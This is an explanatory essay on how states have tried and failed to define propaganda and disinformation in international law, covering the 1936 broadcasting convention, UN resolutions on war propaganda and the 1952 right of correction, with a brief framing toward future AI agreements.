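# Attempts to define propaganda and disinformation in international law, and what they predict for agreements on AI

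## What propaganda and disinformation mean, and what a treaty definition does

Propaganda is organised communication, true or false, meant to influence what an audience believes or does. Disinformation is false or misleading information spread with intent to deceive or harm. Misinformation is spread by accident, according to the United Nations' *Countering Disinformation* page. Governments have made treaties against hostile propaganda since the eighteenth century, at first between pairs of states. In the twentieth century, larger groups of states began trying to prohibit the more dangerous kinds of propaganda and false news, and one early result was a 1936 convention on radio broadcasting. But states have never agreed on a general definition of propaganda or disinformation. They also dispute the main terms in current negotiations on autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence.

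"Propaganda" began as a church term. In 1622 Pope Gregory XV set up a committee of cardinals, the Congregation for the Propagation of the Faith, to oversee foreign missions. By the Cold War the word meant different things in different countries, as *International Propaganda and Developing Countries* (Addis, 1988) describes. In the West it was mostly an insult, while Soviet writers used it approvingly for explaining socialism and disapprovingly, usually with an adjective like "imperialist", for what the other side did.

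"Propaganda" in its pejorative sense makes a poor legal term because each side exempts its own cause. The American Historical Association's *What Is Propaganda?* (1944) noted that if the word covers only promotion for bad ends, American historians could not apply it to Samuel Adams's writings in favour of the American Revolution. A neutral meaning avoids this problem but covers much more, including most of what government press offices do. In *The Problem of Curbing International Propaganda*, the Princeton political scientist John Whitton wrote that the US Department of Agriculture is giving information when it publishes figures on the wheat crop. When officials withhold some of the figures and slant others to win votes, they are making propaganda, though the two can look much alike from the outside.

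### One broadcast, four tests

Arvia and Belmora are two invented neighbouring countries. A week before Belmora's election, Arvia's state radio reports across the border that the Belmoran government has secretly sold the entire national grain reserve, that bread will run short by spring, and that citizens should gather outside the ministry. The government has in fact secretly sold half the reserve. The editor took the figure from a Belmoran newspaper and believed it. The station's director ran the story because Arvia's government wants Belmora's to lose the election.

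The broadcast fails a test of falsity only because the figure is wrong. The shortage is a forecast, which nobody can yet call true or false, and the call to gather is not a statement of fact. If the station had said "half" instead of "entire" and changed nothing else, the broadcast would have passed, and the crowd might have been just as angry.

A test of intent gives a different answer for each person involved. The editor did not mean to deceive anyone, but the director meant to do harm, so the report is disinformation under a test of intent to harm and misinformation under a test of intent to deceive. The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, wants the term "disinformation" confined to statements that the speaker knows to be false, since a looser test also catches honest error and plain disagreement. United Nations bodies have not agreed on a test, and some disregard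 motive altogether. Motive can also be hard to prove, as in Whitton's example of a newspaper that describes intolerable conditions in another country, perhaps in the hope of starting an uprising. The writer might simply be telling the truth.

Under a test of effect, Arvia has broken the rule if the crowd storms the ministry, but the same words are lawful if rain keeps everyone at home. Drafters can use likely effects as the test instead, but then somebody has to predict them. Addis extends the idea further than most, arguing that a one-sided flow of news can weaken a society's institutions, and so count as propaganda, even if nobody meant to weaken them.

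The remaining test is the source. Arvia's government runs the station, so Arvia is responsible for what it transmits. Arvia's responsibility would be different if a private newspaper published the same script, because states are not generally responsible for propaganda by private persons, according to the Duke University law professor Arthur Larson in *The Present Status of Propaganda in International Law*. Larson allowed several exceptions, and thought radio was one because governments control it so closely.

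A rule that depends on the source gives governments a reason to disguise it. When the United States protested in the 1930s about revolutionary propaganda, the Soviet government replied that the material came from the Comintern, the international organisation of communist parties, which it described as private. In 1983 Ghanaian newspapers printed a forged West German embassy dispatch, in which the American ambassador supposedly complained that CIA staff were making too little progress in toppling Ghana's government. Addis uses the case to distinguish the audience, Ghanaians, from the intended victim, the United States. The apparent source, West Germany, was not involved.

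### What negotiators settle when they define a word

A treaty's definition of a word determines what each state must prohibit at home, whom it may accuse abroad and what a court can decide. Article 20(1) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a widely ratified United Nations treaty of 1966, requires states to prohibit by law "any propaganda for war". But the drafters did not define "propaganda" or "war", or use either word elsewhere in the treaty, as Aswad (2023) notes in *Propaganda for War & International Human Rights Standards*.

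Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), readers start from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. A special meaning applies only if the parties intended one, and a written definition is the clearest proof that they did. Without one, Aswad had to rely on English dictionaries, which define propaganda roughly as the deliberate spreading of ideas to promote a cause. That leaves most practical questions open, including whether the speaker must call for war outright or only make listeners readier for one, whether the speech must be false, whether "war" includes civil war, and whether the ban binds governments themselves or only the people they govern.

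States have decided for themselves what the article prohibits. Their reports to the Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the covenant, show that some ban "calls" for war, others "incitement" and others advocacy or support. Colombia's offence covers only conduct meant to provoke another country into war or hostilities against Colombia. The same speech can therefore be a crime in one member state and lawful in another, while both governments believe they have done what the article requires. In 1983 the Committee offered a narrower reading, in which the propaganda must threaten or result in aggression or a breach of the peace contrary to the UN Charter, but its readings are recommendations that states may decline.

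Governments also lack an agreed definition when they accuse each other of propaganda. In 1937 the American government apologised to Nazi Germany for an unfriendly speech about Hitler by New York's mayor, Fiorello La Guardia, but denied any legal responsibility, citing the American tradition of free speech. An agreed definition that included or excluded speech by city officials would have settled whether the government was legally responsible.

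After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Union suspended the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, and RT France sued. The EU's General Court upheld the ban that year, mainly on the basis of European law. It also briefly considered the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits "any" propaganda for war. The court held that this includes repeated, concerted statements in support of an ongoing unlawful war, especially from an outlet under the aggressor's control. That reading may be sensible, but the covenant doesn't define the term, so the judges had to supply a meaning that the states that ratified it had no chance to accept or reject.

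### Treaties, resolutions and voluntary norms

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. It can have any title, such as "convention", "covenant" or "protocol". Once it is in force, the parties must carry it out in good faith.

Signing a treaty is usually not enough to bind a state. Where a treaty requires ratification, the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains, a state that signs shows it is willing to continue the treaty-making process, and must meanwhile refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. It consents to be bound when it later ratifies, which gives it time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. Some states sign but never ratify, so the number of signatures can overstate how many states are bound.

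A state can also join a treaty without accepting all of it by making a reservation, which excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state. The treaty must allow the reservation, and the reservation must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Other parties then owe the reserving state no more under that provision than it owes them. By Aswad's count, seventeen of the covenant's 173 parties attached a reservation or some other statement to the article on propaganda for war. The United States and the five Nordic countries were among those that made reservations. Thailand only explained that it understood "war" to mean war in contravention of international law. A state can leave a treaty altogether by denunciation, a formal notice that it is ending its obligations.

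A resolution of the UN General Assembly does not bind the members that vote on it as a treaty would. Negotiators often call a text a "declaration" to signal that it states aspirations, not binding duties. Some of these texts still come to reflect customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. The usual example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Whitton also thought that exhortation prepares the way for legislation. A voluntary norm, such as the UN's norms for cyberspace, is an agreed expectation of how states will behave that carries no legal duty.

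A government risks less by accepting loose wording in a text that cannot bind it. This may help explain why in 1947 the General Assembly unanimously condemned propaganda likely to provoke a breach of the peace, even though many states later objected to a binding ban.

### Ways of drawing the limit

Negotiators who cannot agree on a general word have other ways to mark what a treaty covers, and these have worked unevenly:

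- A definition by list names specific acts or items and leaves the general term undefined.
- A purpose test draws the limit by what people use or intend a thing for, whatever it is made of.
- A technical threshold puts the limit at a measurable quantity, such as the amount of computation that a developer uses to train an AI model.
- A procedural remedy gives a state a right to a process, such as publication of its reply, in place of a ban on defined content.

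Under the last kind of remedy, Belmora could have its own figure for the grain sale published, and no court would have to rule on what the Arvian editor believed.

### The case for a ban and the case against

In nearly every negotiation, some have argued that content from abroad can endanger peace or a state's independence, so states should have a duty to restrain it. Larson supported this argument with evidence from the years before 1914, when Serbian agitation in Bosnia and Herzegovina was so intense that Austria-Hungary excluded eighty-one Serbian publications. Much of Austria-Hungary's 1914 ultimatum demanded that Serbia condemn and suppress such propaganda. Larson thought that clashes of interest cause wars, but that propaganda can determine whether those clashes erupt. Addis makes the argument about independence on behalf of developing countries. He argues that a people needs accurate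 and balanced information to govern itself, and that a foreign power weakens its ability to do so by planting false news or dominating the supply of news.

The opposing position is that news and opinion should cross borders without state control, which diplomats call the free flow of information. In practice, a government with its own interests decides which content is hostile or false, so a power to ban propaganda becomes a power to censor. Irene Khan, the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression, reported in 2021 that states were using vague laws against disinformation to block, censor and criminalise online speech, according to a summary by Media Rights Agenda, a press freedom group. On this view, the remedy for a false report is a competing report. Hector McNeil, a British delegate, told the UN in 1947 that if one British newspaper got the news wrong, another would correct it,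 whereas nobody could correct *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper.

Whitton drew the opposite conclusion from that example, arguing that an answer helps only if the right people hear it, and that an American reply in the *New York Times* never reached *Pravda*'s readers. Larson replied that most dangerous propaganda comes from governments, and that free speech is not at stake when the speaker is a government. This is a good point, but government speech is hard to separate from private speech in practice. The EU aimed its 2022 ban at state outlets, but its officials then told social media companies to remove ordinary users' posts that contained the banned broadcasts, and told search engines not to display the outlets' content.

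### Whether the law has failed

Scholars do not agree that these attempts have failed. Larson and Whitton argued in a 1964 book that international law already forbade states from spreading warmongering, subversive or defamatory propaganda serious enough to threaten the peace. Larson reasoned that aggressive war is an international crime and that inciting a crime is unlawful under common law, civil codes and Soviet law, so inciting aggressive war is unlawful even without a new treaty. Larson admitted that the rule against defamation had a weaker basis, since governments broke it constantly, and concluded that the problem was a lack of will rather than of ability.

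Whitton, writing for the same symposium in 1966, was more pessimistic about new treaties, because definitions were vague and most governments present their wars as self-defence. Larson's argument has the same problem, since it works only where people already agree on which war is aggressive.

Sixty years later, Smulders (2026), in *International law and the challenge of disinformation*, reached a middle position. States do have duties, under a patchwork of rules that includes the law on subversive, defamatory, terrorist and discriminatory speech, but they wrote much of that law for an analogue age. Their duties include respect for sovereignty and non-intervention, the rule that a state may not coerce another in matters the other is free to decide. Smulders finds that both apply to disinformation in theory but leave a "grey area" in practice, since false information often interferes with a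 state's affairs but amounts to coercion only in limited circumstances. The law of armed conflict is more permissive, and has traditionally classed disinformation as a lawful ruse of war, according to *Liar's war* (2021), which argues that this classification no longer fits the harm civilians can suffer.

The Ukrainian organisation CEDEM takes the bleakest view, complaining in *Disinformation as an instrument of foreign intervention into electoral process* that no international regulation of cyberspace addresses disinformation at all. CEDEM was looking for an instrument that deals with disinformation by name, while Larson and Smulders looked for older rules that cover it under other names and found several. It is fair to say that attempts to define propaganda and disinformation have failed, but too strong to say that the law as a whole has.

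## The 1936 broadcasting convention

The League of Nations discussed false and hostile news for eleven years before it produced a treaty on the subject, and the treaty covered only radio. Delegates had started with newspapers but could agree on very little about their content.

### From newspapers to radio

In 1925 the Chilean delegate, Eliodoro Yanez, asked the League to call on the world's press to help organise peace. The response was friendly but wary (Nordenstreng and Seppä, 2024, *Collaboration of the press in the organisation of peace*). Albert Apponyi of Hungary recalled that a similar proposal he sponsored in 1900 had failed because newspapers were protective of their freedom. The League's Assembly decided to seek expert advice on safer matters, such as quicker and cheaper transmission of news.

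Sixty-three experts met in Geneva in August 1927, among them newspaper owners, journalists, news agency representatives and heads of government press offices. They passed most of their resolutions unanimously, and most concerned practical matters like press rates and postal subscriptions. The resolution on "tendentious news", which passed by 27 votes to two, only asked newspapers and agencies to treat it as their duty to keep out news that was "obviously inaccurate, highly exaggerated, or deliberately distorted", and to consider cooperating across borders to that end. A separate appeal to the press to combat hatred between nations and classes passed unanimously but did not name anything an editor should leave out.

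In December 1930 Poland told the commission preparing the World Disarmament Conference that states could not sensibly reduce their weapons while propaganda of hatred was growing more violent. It called for "moral disarmament", a deliberate effort to calm hostile public opinion, and suggested that every country make war propaganda a crime.

In April 1931, Sweden proposed a clause for a draft convention on preventing war. In a crisis, the parties would publicise the recommendations of the League's Council and try, "so far as their national laws permit", to suppress "verbal or written propaganda designed to prevent a peaceful settlement". The drafting committee broadly agreed with the aim and kept the promise of publicity. It dropped the sentence on suppression, which would have covered newspapers, because national press laws differed and there was no common legislation to build on. It did so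 even though the Swedish clause was modest. The clause applied only in a crisis, defined propaganda by its purpose and let each state's own law override it.

Poland tried again in September 1931 with a memorandum to the delegations of the Disarmament Conference. It suggested punishing people who published false and biased reports, giving the injured side a right of reply, and setting up an international disciplinary tribunal for journalists and an international information bureau. Journalists and government press officers discussed the problem at Copenhagen in 1932 and Madrid in 1933. They preferred the gentler remedy of having governments release accurate news quickly, so that reporters had less need of rumours. The Disarmament Conference's own committee drafted articles on education, cinema and broadcasting in November 1933, but it never properly dealt with the press, and the conference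 collapsed.

Meanwhile, the League was dealing with radio separately. In September 1931 the Assembly expanded a study of educational broadcasting by the League's Institute of Intellectual Co-operation in Paris to cover radio's effect on international relations. Governments received a first draft treaty in early 1934 and two more drafts after that. Radio was probably an easier subject than the press because governments ran or licensed most stations, so they could promise to control broadcasts without needing new powers over newspapers.

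### The Geneva conference

Delegates from 37 states met in Geneva on 17 September 1936. Germany, Japan and the United States were absent, as Bloch (1938) noted in *Sonst Abkommen*, a survey of new treaties in a German law journal. Italy took part until 22 September, the day before the conference ended, then left because of the situation created by its conflict with Abyssinia (Ethiopia). The League of Nations' *Final Act* (1936) reproduces a cordial letter from the Italian delegate, Giuseppe De Michelis, hoping that the finished text would attract as many states as possible.

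Eighteen states signed at once, while Italy and Hungary withheld their signatures, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Influence of Radio* (1936). By the May 1937 deadline, 28 states had signed. Poland, whose proposals had helped start the process, attended the conference but did not sign.

### What the articles require

The League of Nations published the official text in 1937 as the *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*. None of its fifteen articles defines propaganda or uses the word, which appears only in a declaration that Spain attached to its signature. The drafters wrote the convention's rules in terms of incitement, incorrect statements and harm to "good international understanding", and they did not define those either.

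Article 1 deals with subversion. Each party must prohibit, and stop without delay, any broadcast from its territory that harms good international understanding and is "of such a character as to incite" people anywhere to acts against the internal order or security of a party's territory. The test is the broadcast's likely effect, regardless of whether the content is true or the broadcaster meant to cause trouble.

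Under Article 2, parties must ensure that their stations do not incite war against another party or acts likely to lead to war. The duty protects only other parties, so a station could call for war against a state outside the convention without breaching this article.

Article 3 deals with falsehood, and is the most carefully built of the four. Its first paragraph covers a broadcast that is likely to harm good international understanding through statements whose incorrectness "is or ought to be known" to the people responsible. That catches deliberate lies and also careless mistakes, so it goes further than a ban on disinformation. An honest mistake that survived proper checking is not a breach. But the second paragraph requires the state to have any harmful incorrect statement corrected as soon as possible, even if nobody could have spotted the error beforehand. In the earlier Arvian example,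 the editor who trusted a newspaper's figure for the grain sale would at least have to correct it on air. (The United Nations later took up a related idea as the right of correction.)

Under Article 4, stations must broadcast only verified information about international relations, especially in a crisis, and the people responsible must use all means within their power to verify it. Article 5, the one article meant to encourage good broadcasts, requires states to supply each other, on request, with material about their own country's life and civilisation.

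The convention also covered stations that governments did not run. Article 6 required a state to instruct its own broadcasting service and to write suitable conditions into the charters, concessions or regulations governing independent ones. A government therefore could not excuse a broadcast from its territory by saying that the station was private.

Article 7 sets out how parties settle disputes over the meaning or application of the convention. They first try diplomacy. If that fails, they use any existing arrangements between them, and if there are none, they must go to arbitration or a court. If they can't agree on which, either side can take the case to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League-era world court, if both accept its statute, or otherwise to an arbitral tribunal. The parties can also agree to ask the League's committee on intellectual cooperation to mediate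 before they take any of these steps. The conference recommended that a small panel, including a nominee of the broadcasters' union, handle such requests and report within six weeks.

The weakest phrase in the convention is "good international understanding", because almost any criticism of a foreign government could harm such understanding. The delegates seem to have noticed this problem. They recommended that states consider the effect of broadcasts that offend other peoples' national, political, religious or social sentiments. They also recorded that the convention created obligations only for acts "of an obviously serious nature", and suggested that the parties study whether to extend it. However, they put this limit in the recommendations, which were not binding.

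Britain read the convention narrowly. In July 1937, a member of Parliament asked whether it would stop signatories from answering hostile propaganda in foreign languages. The junior foreign minister, Viscount Cranborne, replied that it would not. Articles 3 and 4, he said, left "the right of propaganda" alone and prohibited only "falsehoods on questions of fact" (Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, 1937). On this reading, a state could broadcast one-sided material as long as the facts were right and it did not incite revolt or war. Yet according to Bloch, the conference had recommended, at Britain's urging, particular vigilance over broadcasts in languages that the station's home audience did not usually speak.

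### Jamming, self-help and reciprocity

Each state agreed to police its own stations, and to take complaints about another state's stations to diplomats and then to a court. This process was too slow for broadcasts, which can start a riot in an evening. Even the recommended panel had six weeks to report. Three states signed with declarations about what they might do while a complaint was pending.

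- Belgium declared that the convention did not affect a state's right to jam improper broadcasts from abroad, meaning to drown them out with a signal of its own, so far as international law already gave it that right.
- Spain, where a civil war had begun two months before, reserved the right to use "all possible means" to stop propaganda that breached the convention and threatened its internal order, if the convention's own procedure could not stop it immediately.
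- The Soviet Union kept any right it had under international law to take reciprocal measures against an offending country until the Article 7 procedure was complete. It also declared that the convention should create no formal obligations between parties that had no diplomatic relations with each other.

Formally, the Belgian declaration and the Soviet one on reciprocity changed little, because both were limited to existing rights, while Spain's was broader. But all three allowed the offended government to decide that a broadcast was improper and act before any court had considered it. Because terms such as "incite" and "good international understanding" were so loose, a government that wanted to block foreign news could easily present jamming as self-defence. The second Soviet declaration also removed the convention's protection between states hostile to each other, which were the most likely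 to need it.

As it turned out, the declarations had no legal effect before the war, because Belgium, Spain and the Soviet Union all failed to ratify.

### Testing an Italian broadcast

In 1936 Italy was broadcasting daily from Bari, on its Adriatic coast, in Arabic, Greek and other Mediterranean languages. *Europe in Propaganda War* (Callender, 1936), a *New York Times* report, described programmes that mixed opera with praise of fascism and attacks on the British. Listeners included people in Egypt and in Palestine, which Britain governed under a League mandate. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, complained to Rome, but the broadcasts continued.

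The convention did not bind Italy, which never signed or joined it. To see how the text would have worked, suppose that Italy and Britain had both been parties and that the convention had covered Palestine. Article 14 excluded colonies and mandates unless the governing state declared otherwise, so Britain had to extend the convention to Palestine separately, which it did in July 1939.

In a hypothetical broadcast, Radio Bari reports in Arabic that British police have shot dead twelve strikers in Jaffa, and urges listeners to drive the British out.

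In the first version, nobody has been shot, and the station has repeated a rumour without checking it. Italy has breached Article 3, because the report is likely to damage relations with Britain and the staff ought to have known that it was wrong. Italy must stop the broadcast and have it corrected. The call to drive the British out probably also breaches Article 1, whether or not the station checked the story.

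In the second version, the police did shoot twelve strikers. Article 3 no longer applies because no statement is incorrect, but Article 1 still requires Italy to stop a true report if it comes with an open call to revolt.

If the announcer left out the call to revolt but read out the twelve names every night during a strike, a British lawyer could argue that the repetition was of such a character as to incite disorder. An Italian lawyer could answer that it was news, and that the delegates had limited the convention to obviously serious acts. The articles do not settle the question. The phrase "good international understanding" does not settle it either, since an accurate report of a massacre can damage relations more than a lie about something trivial. If the British argument won, a government with something to hide could use the treaty against accurate reporting.

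The method Callender described at the Bari station would have been even harder to bring under the convention. The station broadcast many extracts from foreign newspapers, chosen to suggest that the world's press, including liberal papers, admired fascism. Each quotation could be genuine while the overall impression was false. Article 3 covers incorrect "statements", and it is doubtful whether a misleading selection of correct ones would count.

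Cranborne told Parliament that the convention's main undertakings applied only between signatories, but that Articles 3 and 4 could possibly be held to affect relations with other states too. If so, a British station that broadcast careless falsehoods about Italy might have breached the convention, even though Italy had not joined and the convention did not restrict what its station at Bari broadcast about Britain.

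### Who joined and who stayed out

The convention needed six ratifications or accessions to come into force, which it did on 2 April 1938. The United Nations' *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*, the official record of the parties, shows that the first six were Australia, India, Britain, Denmark, New Zealand and South Africa, all but Denmark members of the British Empire and Commonwealth. By February 1940 there were 21 parties, including France, Brazil, Egypt, the Netherlands, Switzerland and four Nordic countries, but 15 of the 28 signatories had still not ratified.

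Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States did not join the convention. According to Hansard, a British minister confirmed in 1938 that the Soviet Union had not ratified it. The convention therefore did not bind several of the busiest political broadcasters in Europe. Callender reported that Munich's station had tried to stir up revolt in Austria before the murder of its chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, and that Moscow was broadcasting explanations of Bolshevism in ten languages.

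Nordenstreng and Seppä call the convention a landmark but "too little too late", because radio propaganda kept escalating until it peaked in the Second World War. *The League of Nations and the Mass Media* (Nordenstreng and Seppä, 1986), an earlier version of their study, quotes the former League official Egon Ranshofen-Wertheimer, who conceded that the League's work on news may have produced no tangible results. He blamed the spread of dictatorship after 1933, which destroyed the free press that the work depended on.

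That explanation fits the record better than one based on the wording. Italy's farewell letter contained no complaint about the text, and 28 governments signed despite the vague terms, which may even have made signing easier. But the states most likely to break the rules had not accepted them, so the convention's first years provide little evidence about whether the rules could have worked.

### An attempt at revival

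After the war, the League no longer existed to carry out its functions under the convention. The UN General Assembly tried to fix this in 1954 with resolution 841, *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*. It asked the parties whether they wanted to transfer these functions to the United Nations, and told the Secretary-General to draft a protocol that would do so and open the convention to more states.

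It also wanted two new kinds of article. One would require parties to refrain from "unfair attacks or slanders" against other peoples and to report facts truthfully and objectively. The other would forbid them to interfere with the reception of foreign broadcasts in their territory. According to *Jamming and the Law of International Communications*, the Soviet Union had been jamming Western stations since 1948, so the second article would have prohibited an established Soviet practice. It would also have ended the right that Belgium had tried to preserve in 1936.

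The proposed protocol gave each side in the Cold War something to like and something to refuse. Governments worried about hostile radio would have gained a wider ban on content, since an attack can be "unfair" without being false or inciting anyone. The protocol would also have banned jamming, which suited governments that wanted their broadcasts heard abroad. The official record of the convention lists no such protocol, and it shows no new party for more than a decade after the resolution. Between 1966 and 1972 Laos, Malta, the Holy See, Cameroon, Mauritius and Bulgaria joined the original convention, three of them as former colonies taking over an existing obligation.

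### The Soviet Union joins and four Western states leave

In September 1982 the Soviet news agency TASS reported that the Soviet leadership had approved ratification. A minister told the House of Lords about the report the following month (Hansard, 1982). The Soviet Union deposited its ratification on 3 February 1983, more than 46 years after signing.

The Soviet Union replaced its 1936 declarations with stronger ones. In a reservation to Article 7, it refused to go to arbitration or court unless every party to the dispute agreed in that case. It also reserved the right to take "any measures" to protect its interests if other states broke the convention or otherwise encroached on those interests. In 1936 it had claimed only the right to take countermeasures that international law allowed, and only until the dispute procedure was over. Under the new terms, it could accuse another party of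 inciting disorder, refuse to let a court or arbitrator decide the dispute, and respond as it saw fit, even to a broadcast that didn't break the convention.

Britain objected in December 1983. It did not accept the Soviet reservation to Article 7, and said the Soviet declaration would be incompatible with the convention's object and purpose if it was meant to change the legal effect of any provision. Britain still regarded the convention as in force between the two countries. Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Afghanistan and Mongolia joined the convention in 1984 and 1985, all with similar reservations to Article 7. Czechoslovakia and Mongolia withdrew theirs in 1990 and 1991, as communist rule was ending.

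Over the same years four Western parties denounced the convention. The Netherlands gave notice on 10 October 1982, France on 13 April 1984, Australia on 17 May 1985 and Britain on 24 July 1985. The United Nations record includes a reason only for France. The French government explained that its broadcasting system under a law of 29 July 1982 did not appear compatible with the convention. That law ended the state's monopoly on programming. The government may have felt it could no longer promise to stop broadcasts "without delay", although the record does not show which article caused the difficulty.

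Only coincidences of timing suggest that the other three departures were a response to Moscow. The Dutch notice came nineteen days after the TASS report, and all four departures fell during or soon after a dispute at the United Nations over whether a state needed another's consent to beam satellite television into its territory.

There is slightly more evidence about Britain. In May 1985 a Foreign Office minister, Tim Renton, told Parliament that Soviet jamming of the BBC violated the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 East–West agreement, and the convention of the International Telecommunication Union (Hansard, 1985). He did not mention the 1936 convention, although both countries were then parties to it. That convention contained no ban on jamming that Britain could cite, but the Soviet Union could use Articles 1 and 3 to complain about the BBC. The treaty now had only disadvantages for a government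 in Britain's position, and Britain left it two months after Renton's answer.

Some Western parties stayed. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden are still listed with no denunciation, even though all four made reservations to the ban on propaganda for war in the 1966 covenant. They may have stayed because the 1936 duties are narrower, applying only to broadcasting stations and, on war, only to incitement.

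The convention is still in force. Under Article 13 it would lapse only if denunciations left fewer than six parties. Zimbabwe confirmed in 1998 that it had inherited the treaty from Southern Rhodesia. The latest state to accede was Liberia, on 16 September 2005.

No state appears to have brought a dispute under Article 7. Before the war, the most likely defendants were not parties, and when the Soviet Union and its allies later joined, they refused to be taken to court without their consent. So no judge or arbitrator has had to decide what a broadcaster "ought" to know, or how much harm to good international understanding is too much.

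## False news and propaganda for war at the United Nations, 1947 to 1966

The United Nations Charter of 1945 does not mention propaganda, even though Nazi Germany had used radio to prepare for war. In *Efforts to Curb Dangerous Propaganda*, Whitton (1947) argued that the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on a narrow treaty. They had little chance of agreeing on press freedom, because Soviet delegates insisted on censorship and state ownership. But both seemed to oppose propaganda for aggressive war, so Whitton urged the United States to call a conference on that subject alone. Whitton raised the main difficulty only in the last footnote, which was whether such a treaty would oblige the American government to curb newspapers that printed loose talk of a "preventive war".

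### The argument over warmongering

In September 1947 Andrei Vyshinsky, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, told the General Assembly that the American press was campaigning for a new war. He named eight people as warmongers, including John Foster Dulles, an American delegate to the Assembly, and proposed a resolution. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles security questions, debated it for most of a week in October and adopted a different text, which became resolution 110 (II).

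| | Soviet draft | Resolution 110 (II) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it accuses | "Reactionary circles", particularly in the United States, Turkey and Greece | Nobody by name; it covers propaganda "in whatsoever country conducted" |
| What it condemns | "Criminal propaganda for a new war", containing open appeals for aggression | Propaganda "designed or likely to provoke or encourage" a threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression |
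| What governments should do | Prohibit war propaganda in any form, with criminal penalties | Promote friendly relations and spread information about people's desire for peace |
| Governments that tolerate such propaganda | They violate the Charter | No mention |
| Disarmament | Speed it up | No mention |

More than twenty states opposed all or part of the Soviet draft. Warren Austin of the United States said it demanded censorship. Hector McNeil of Britain asked why it named only three countries when people had used equally intemperate language in Moscow. Carl Berendsen of New Zealand asked who would agree that President Truman or Winston Churchill was a warmonger.

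The committee's report, the UN General Assembly's *Measures to be taken against propaganda* (1947), records the votes. Poland offered a new version of the first paragraph, which the Soviet Union accepted, but the committee rejected it by 23 votes to 18. It also rejected the paragraph on criminal penalties, by 42 votes to six. The committee then adopted a joint text from Australia, Canada and France by 56 votes to none, with the United States and the Soviet Union both in favour. The General Assembly approved this text without a vote on 3 November.

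Both sides could support the resolution because it condemned something neither admitted doing. The Soviet Union could quote it against American newspapers, and the United States avoided any duty to censor them. The sentence asking governments to act was the most contested part. As amended by the United States, it passed by only 22 votes to 17, with 14 abstentions. The final version asks each government to take "appropriate steps within its constitutional limits", so the US government could cite its constitution's protection of free speech.

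The resolution's test is broad because either intent or likely effect is enough for condemnation, even if a statement is true. But the phrase "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression" comes from Article 39 of the Charter, which leaves that determination to the Security Council, where both superpowers had a veto. The resolution also uses the word "propaganda" inconsistently, since it includes a request that governments promote friendship "by all means of publicity and propaganda available to them".

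The two sides soon gave the resolution different meanings. UN General Assembly records show that a delegate from Soviet Ukraine complained in 1952 that war propaganda had not diminished. He said the Assembly had recommended measures to prohibit it. In fact, the First Committee had voted down the Soviet paragraph on prohibition. A later proposal in the General Assembly would have called on governments to observe the resolution strictly and to act against all propaganda "tending to create hostility and hatred" among nations, a much wider test than the one adopted in 1947.

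Meanwhile, the UN General Assembly had extended the idea of propaganda to include blocking information. Its *Condemnation of propaganda against peace* (1950), or resolution 381 (V), reaffirmed the 1947 text and declared that propaganda against peace includes measures that isolate peoples from the outside world by preventing the press and radio from reporting international events. Under this definition, Soviet censorship and jamming were propaganda.

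### Three drafts from Geneva

The Assembly had already decided in 1946 to hold a conference on freedom of information. The conference met in Geneva from 23 March to 21 April 1948, and false news was only one item on a long agenda. Whitton had objected that radio propaganda was a distinct problem and needed its own conference, with the kind of preparation that went into the 1936 broadcasting convention.

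The conference sent three draft conventions to the UN General Assembly, each based on a proposal from a different Western government:

- The American draft dealt with gathering news and sending it across borders. The version that the State Department had released in September 1947 would have let correspondents enter and leave each party's territory freely and send out their reports without censorship.
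- The French draft would have given a state a right to answer false or distorted reports about it.
- The British draft dealt with freedom of information in general, including the grounds on which a government could restrict it.

The conference also adopted a resolution against war propaganda, which Larson later cited as evidence that states already regarded such propaganda as illegal.

In 1949 the UN General Assembly's Third Committee, which handles human rights, debated how strong a right of correction should be. The United States would not let foreign governments order American news organisations to print anything, and it did not want that power over foreign newspapers either. Its delegate told the committee that compulsory correction would be "a very dangerous form of governmental control". The United States could accept the French idea of a right of correction if publication remained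 voluntary.

The UN General Assembly's *Draft Convention on the International Transmission of News* (1949) therefore combined the American and French drafts. The Assembly approved it on 13 May by 33 votes to six, with 13 abstentions. The American delegate Erwin Canham called it the first attempt to write a charter for newsgathering into international law, according to *Freedom of information* (1949), a report in the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*. But the Assembly decided not to open the convention for signature until it had dealt with the British draft.

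The UN never adopted the draft Convention on Freedom of Information. Delegations kept proposing further grounds for restricting news, and Britain and the United States lost interest in a text that would have endorsed them. The General Assembly's Third Committee was still arguing over individual articles in the early 1960s. By then a Venezuelan delegate, Zuloaga, had told the committee that he would have preferred to start with a declaration, because states that joined a convention would accept duties that other states could ignore.

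The UN General Assembly never opened the American rules on newsgathering for signature. France's proposal survived because the Assembly separated it from the combined text in December 1952 and offered it to states as a separate treaty, the *Convention on the International Right of Correction* (1952).

### How the right of correction works

The convention's procedural remedy works in four steps:

1. A state contends that a news dispatch sent from one country to another is false or distorted, and that it could injure the state's relations with others or its national prestige or dignity.
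2. The state writes its own version of the facts, without comment and no longer than necessary. It sends this "communiqué", with the exact text of the dispatch, to the government of a member state where the dispatch appeared. It also sends a copy to the correspondent or news agency responsible.
3. Within five clear days, the receiving government must release the communiqué to the news organisations in its territory, whatever it thinks of the facts.
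4. If it does not, the complaining state may send the communiqué to the UN Secretary-General, who must publicise it within ten clear days. The complaining state may also treat the other government's next communiqué in the same way.

The convention avoids most of the problems of definition because it does not require officials to decide whether the dispatch was false or what its author intended, but it also does not require newspapers to print the correction.

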